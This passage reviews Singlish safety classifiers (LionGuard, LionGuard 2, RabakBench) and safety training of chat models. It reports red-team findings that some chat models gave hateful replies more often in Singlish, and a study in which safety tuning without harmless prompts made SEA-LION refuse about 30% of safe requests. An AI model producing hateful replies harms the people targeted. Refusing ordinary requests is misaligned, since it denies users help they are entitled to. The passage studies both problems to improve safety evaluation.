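1. They collected 8.9 million comments from a local forum, HardwareZone, and from Singapore groups on Reddit. Few of the comments were unsafe, so they drew 69,000 from threads on controversial topics or with offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest. This gave them 138,000 texts.
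2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 labelled every text for seven kinds of harm, with Singlish examples and definitions of local slang in the instructions. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, because it called nearly everything unsafe.
3. For the overall safe-or-unsafe label, they kept only the 99,597 texts on which all three models agreed.
4. They trained a simple linear classifier on the texts' embeddings, which came from an existing model.

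Two measures describe how such a filter performs:

- precision = unsafe texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged
- recall = unsafe texts flagged ÷ all unsafe texts

At the usual threshold, LionGuard had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.81, while OpenAI's Moderation API had 0.74 and 0.56. LionGuard missed far fewer unsafe texts but raised more false alarms. It scored 0.82 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the two measures over all thresholds. OpenAI's API scored 0.68, Google's Perspective API 0.59 and Meta's LlamaGuard 0.46. Random guessing would score about 0.08, since roughly 8% of the texts were unsafe.

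The comparison is somewhat biased in LionGuard's favour. The same three models labelled its training data and the test data, so LionGuard, unlike the general filters, had been trained to match their labels. The test also left out texts to which the three models gave conflicting labels, and these are probably the hardest to classify.

People often disagreed as well. Foo and Khoo hired 95 workers who understood Singlish to label 11,997 of the texts, with three workers for each. All three gave the same overall label to only 52.9% of the texts. Only 3,332 texts had unanimous labels from both the workers and the models, and on these the two groups matched 94.1% of the time. This supports the models' labels well for clear cases but much less for disputed ones.

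### RabakBench

General filters have improved since then. Chua and colleagues built a newer test, RabakBench, with 1,341 Singlish texts, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Most are local web comments or such comments rewritten as requests to a chatbot. The other 293 come from an automated search for texts that at least one of five existing filters, including the first LionGuard, misclassified.

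The results use F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 scores for Singlish below are multiplied by 100. Those for the two LionGuard versions and OpenAI's filter come from *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Chua and colleagues.

| Filter | F1 in Singlish | Used in the search for hard texts |
|---|---|---|
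| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | no |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 81.7 | no |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | no |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | no |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | yes |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | yes |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | no |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58.4 | yes (an earlier version) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | yes |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | no |

Because 76.6% of the benchmark's texts are unsafe, a filter that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87 (precision 0.766, recall 1). Only LionGuard 2 scored higher. F1 on this benchmark is therefore a poor measure of false alarms, which matter most to people who use Singlish for ordinary conversation. Separate results for the 23.4% of texts that are safe would be more informative.

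Searching for hard texts also disadvantages the filters used to find them. This may help explain why the first LionGuard, which beat OpenAI's filter in its own test, scored lower here.

Chua and colleagues report that WildGuard averaged 86.1 on English benchmarks but 47.3 on RabakBench. Most of the drop comes from RabakBench's translated texts, as WildGuard scored 78.9 in Singlish and only 2.3 in Tamil. The smaller drop from English to Singlish does not isolate the effect of dialect, because the English benchmarks use different texts and RabakBench has no standard English versions of its Singlish texts.

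### What LionGuard 2 changed

LionGuard 2 needs only 26,207 training texts. About 78% are local comments, 8% are local comments rewritten as chatbot requests, and the rest are English texts from public datasets. It uses a stronger embedding model from OpenAI, followed by a small neural network that can be trained in under two minutes. The network gives an overall safe-or-unsafe score and separate scores for six kinds of harm, four of them with two levels of severity.

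The new version also covers Chinese, Malay and, less reliably, Tamil. The researchers added no separate training texts in these languages and relied on the embedding model to place similar meanings close together across languages. When they tried adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil texts, the Tamil results got worse, perhaps because the translations lost some of the harmful meaning.

Tan and colleagues tested how much the local text contributed by training the same architecture on different data. The average F1 was 80.3 with Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 with public English datasets alone, and 81.5 with both. The English data therefore added little, while leaving out the local data lowered F1 by 36 points. Misspellings and odd punctuation lowered LionGuard 2's Singlish F1 by only 1.5 points, compared with 11.8 for OpenAI's filter.

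LionGuard 2's lead on RabakBench is probably smaller in practice than in the table. The two projects share several researchers, the same categories of harm and the same three labelling models, so LionGuard 2 again had an advantage in learning what counts as unsafe on the test. It had the highest score on two of four general English benchmarks, but on OpenAI's moderation dataset it scored 70.5, compared with 82.2 for Llama Guard 3.

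Government agencies already use LionGuard 2. It runs on AI Guardian, which GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* describes as the agency's platform for safety testing and governance. It can check both users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Only the public sector can use the hosted service, but GovTech has released the model for research and public-interest use. It has also released a lighter version that uses an open embedding model from Google, so developers do not have to depend on OpenAI. The evidence for LionGuard 2's accuracy comes from benchmarks, and data on how often it wrongly blocks public servants or citizens would be useful.

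### Chat models in Singlish

*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested how six chat models replied to hateful statements in a conversation. Five of them gave hateful replies more often in Singlish than in English, but most of the rates were tiny. GPT-4o mini's rose from 0% to 0.09%, or about two replies in 2,314, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.35% to 0.69%. The clearest increases were SeaLLM's, from 2.9% to 8.8%, and Qwen2.5 7B's, from 0% to 2.4%. SEA-LION, which like SeaLLM is built for Southeast Asia, gave hateful replies slightly less often in Singlish. GPT-4o mini judged all the replies, including its own, and the English and Singlish sets differed in size, so the smallest differences mean little.

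In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-LION directly on Singlish. They turned the forum texts collected for LionGuard into prompts, and GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe ones. After supervised fine-tuning, they compared two kinds of preference training, DPO and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). DPO needs pairs of answers, which they had only for unsafe prompts. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, so they could also train on helpful answers to safe prompts. The results below are percentages on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts.

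| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 0.2 | 50.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4 | 24.0 | 8.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3 | 30.6 | 8.4 |

The last two rows show why harmless examples matter. The method was the same, but without safe prompts the model refused about 30 times as many harmless requests. It would have looked almost as good in a test that used only unsafe prompts. Azmi and colleagues did not test for this risk in Indonesian.

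The paper's abstract gives the reduction in toxicity as 99%, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The 8.7% probably overstates the remaining toxicity, because the model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts, so nearly all the replies that LionGuard flagged as toxic must have been refusals. Some of these refusals may have repeated offensive words from the prompt.

The study has no matching standard English prompts, so it cannot show whether SEA-LION was less safe in Singlish to begin with. It does offer some evidence that safety training can carry over from a dialect to the standard language. After SFT and KTO in Singlish, the share of toxic replies on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated English statements about minority groups, fell from 19.5% to 5.9%. Lim and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless prompts in standard English, so some of that fall may be because the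 model had become more cautious in general.
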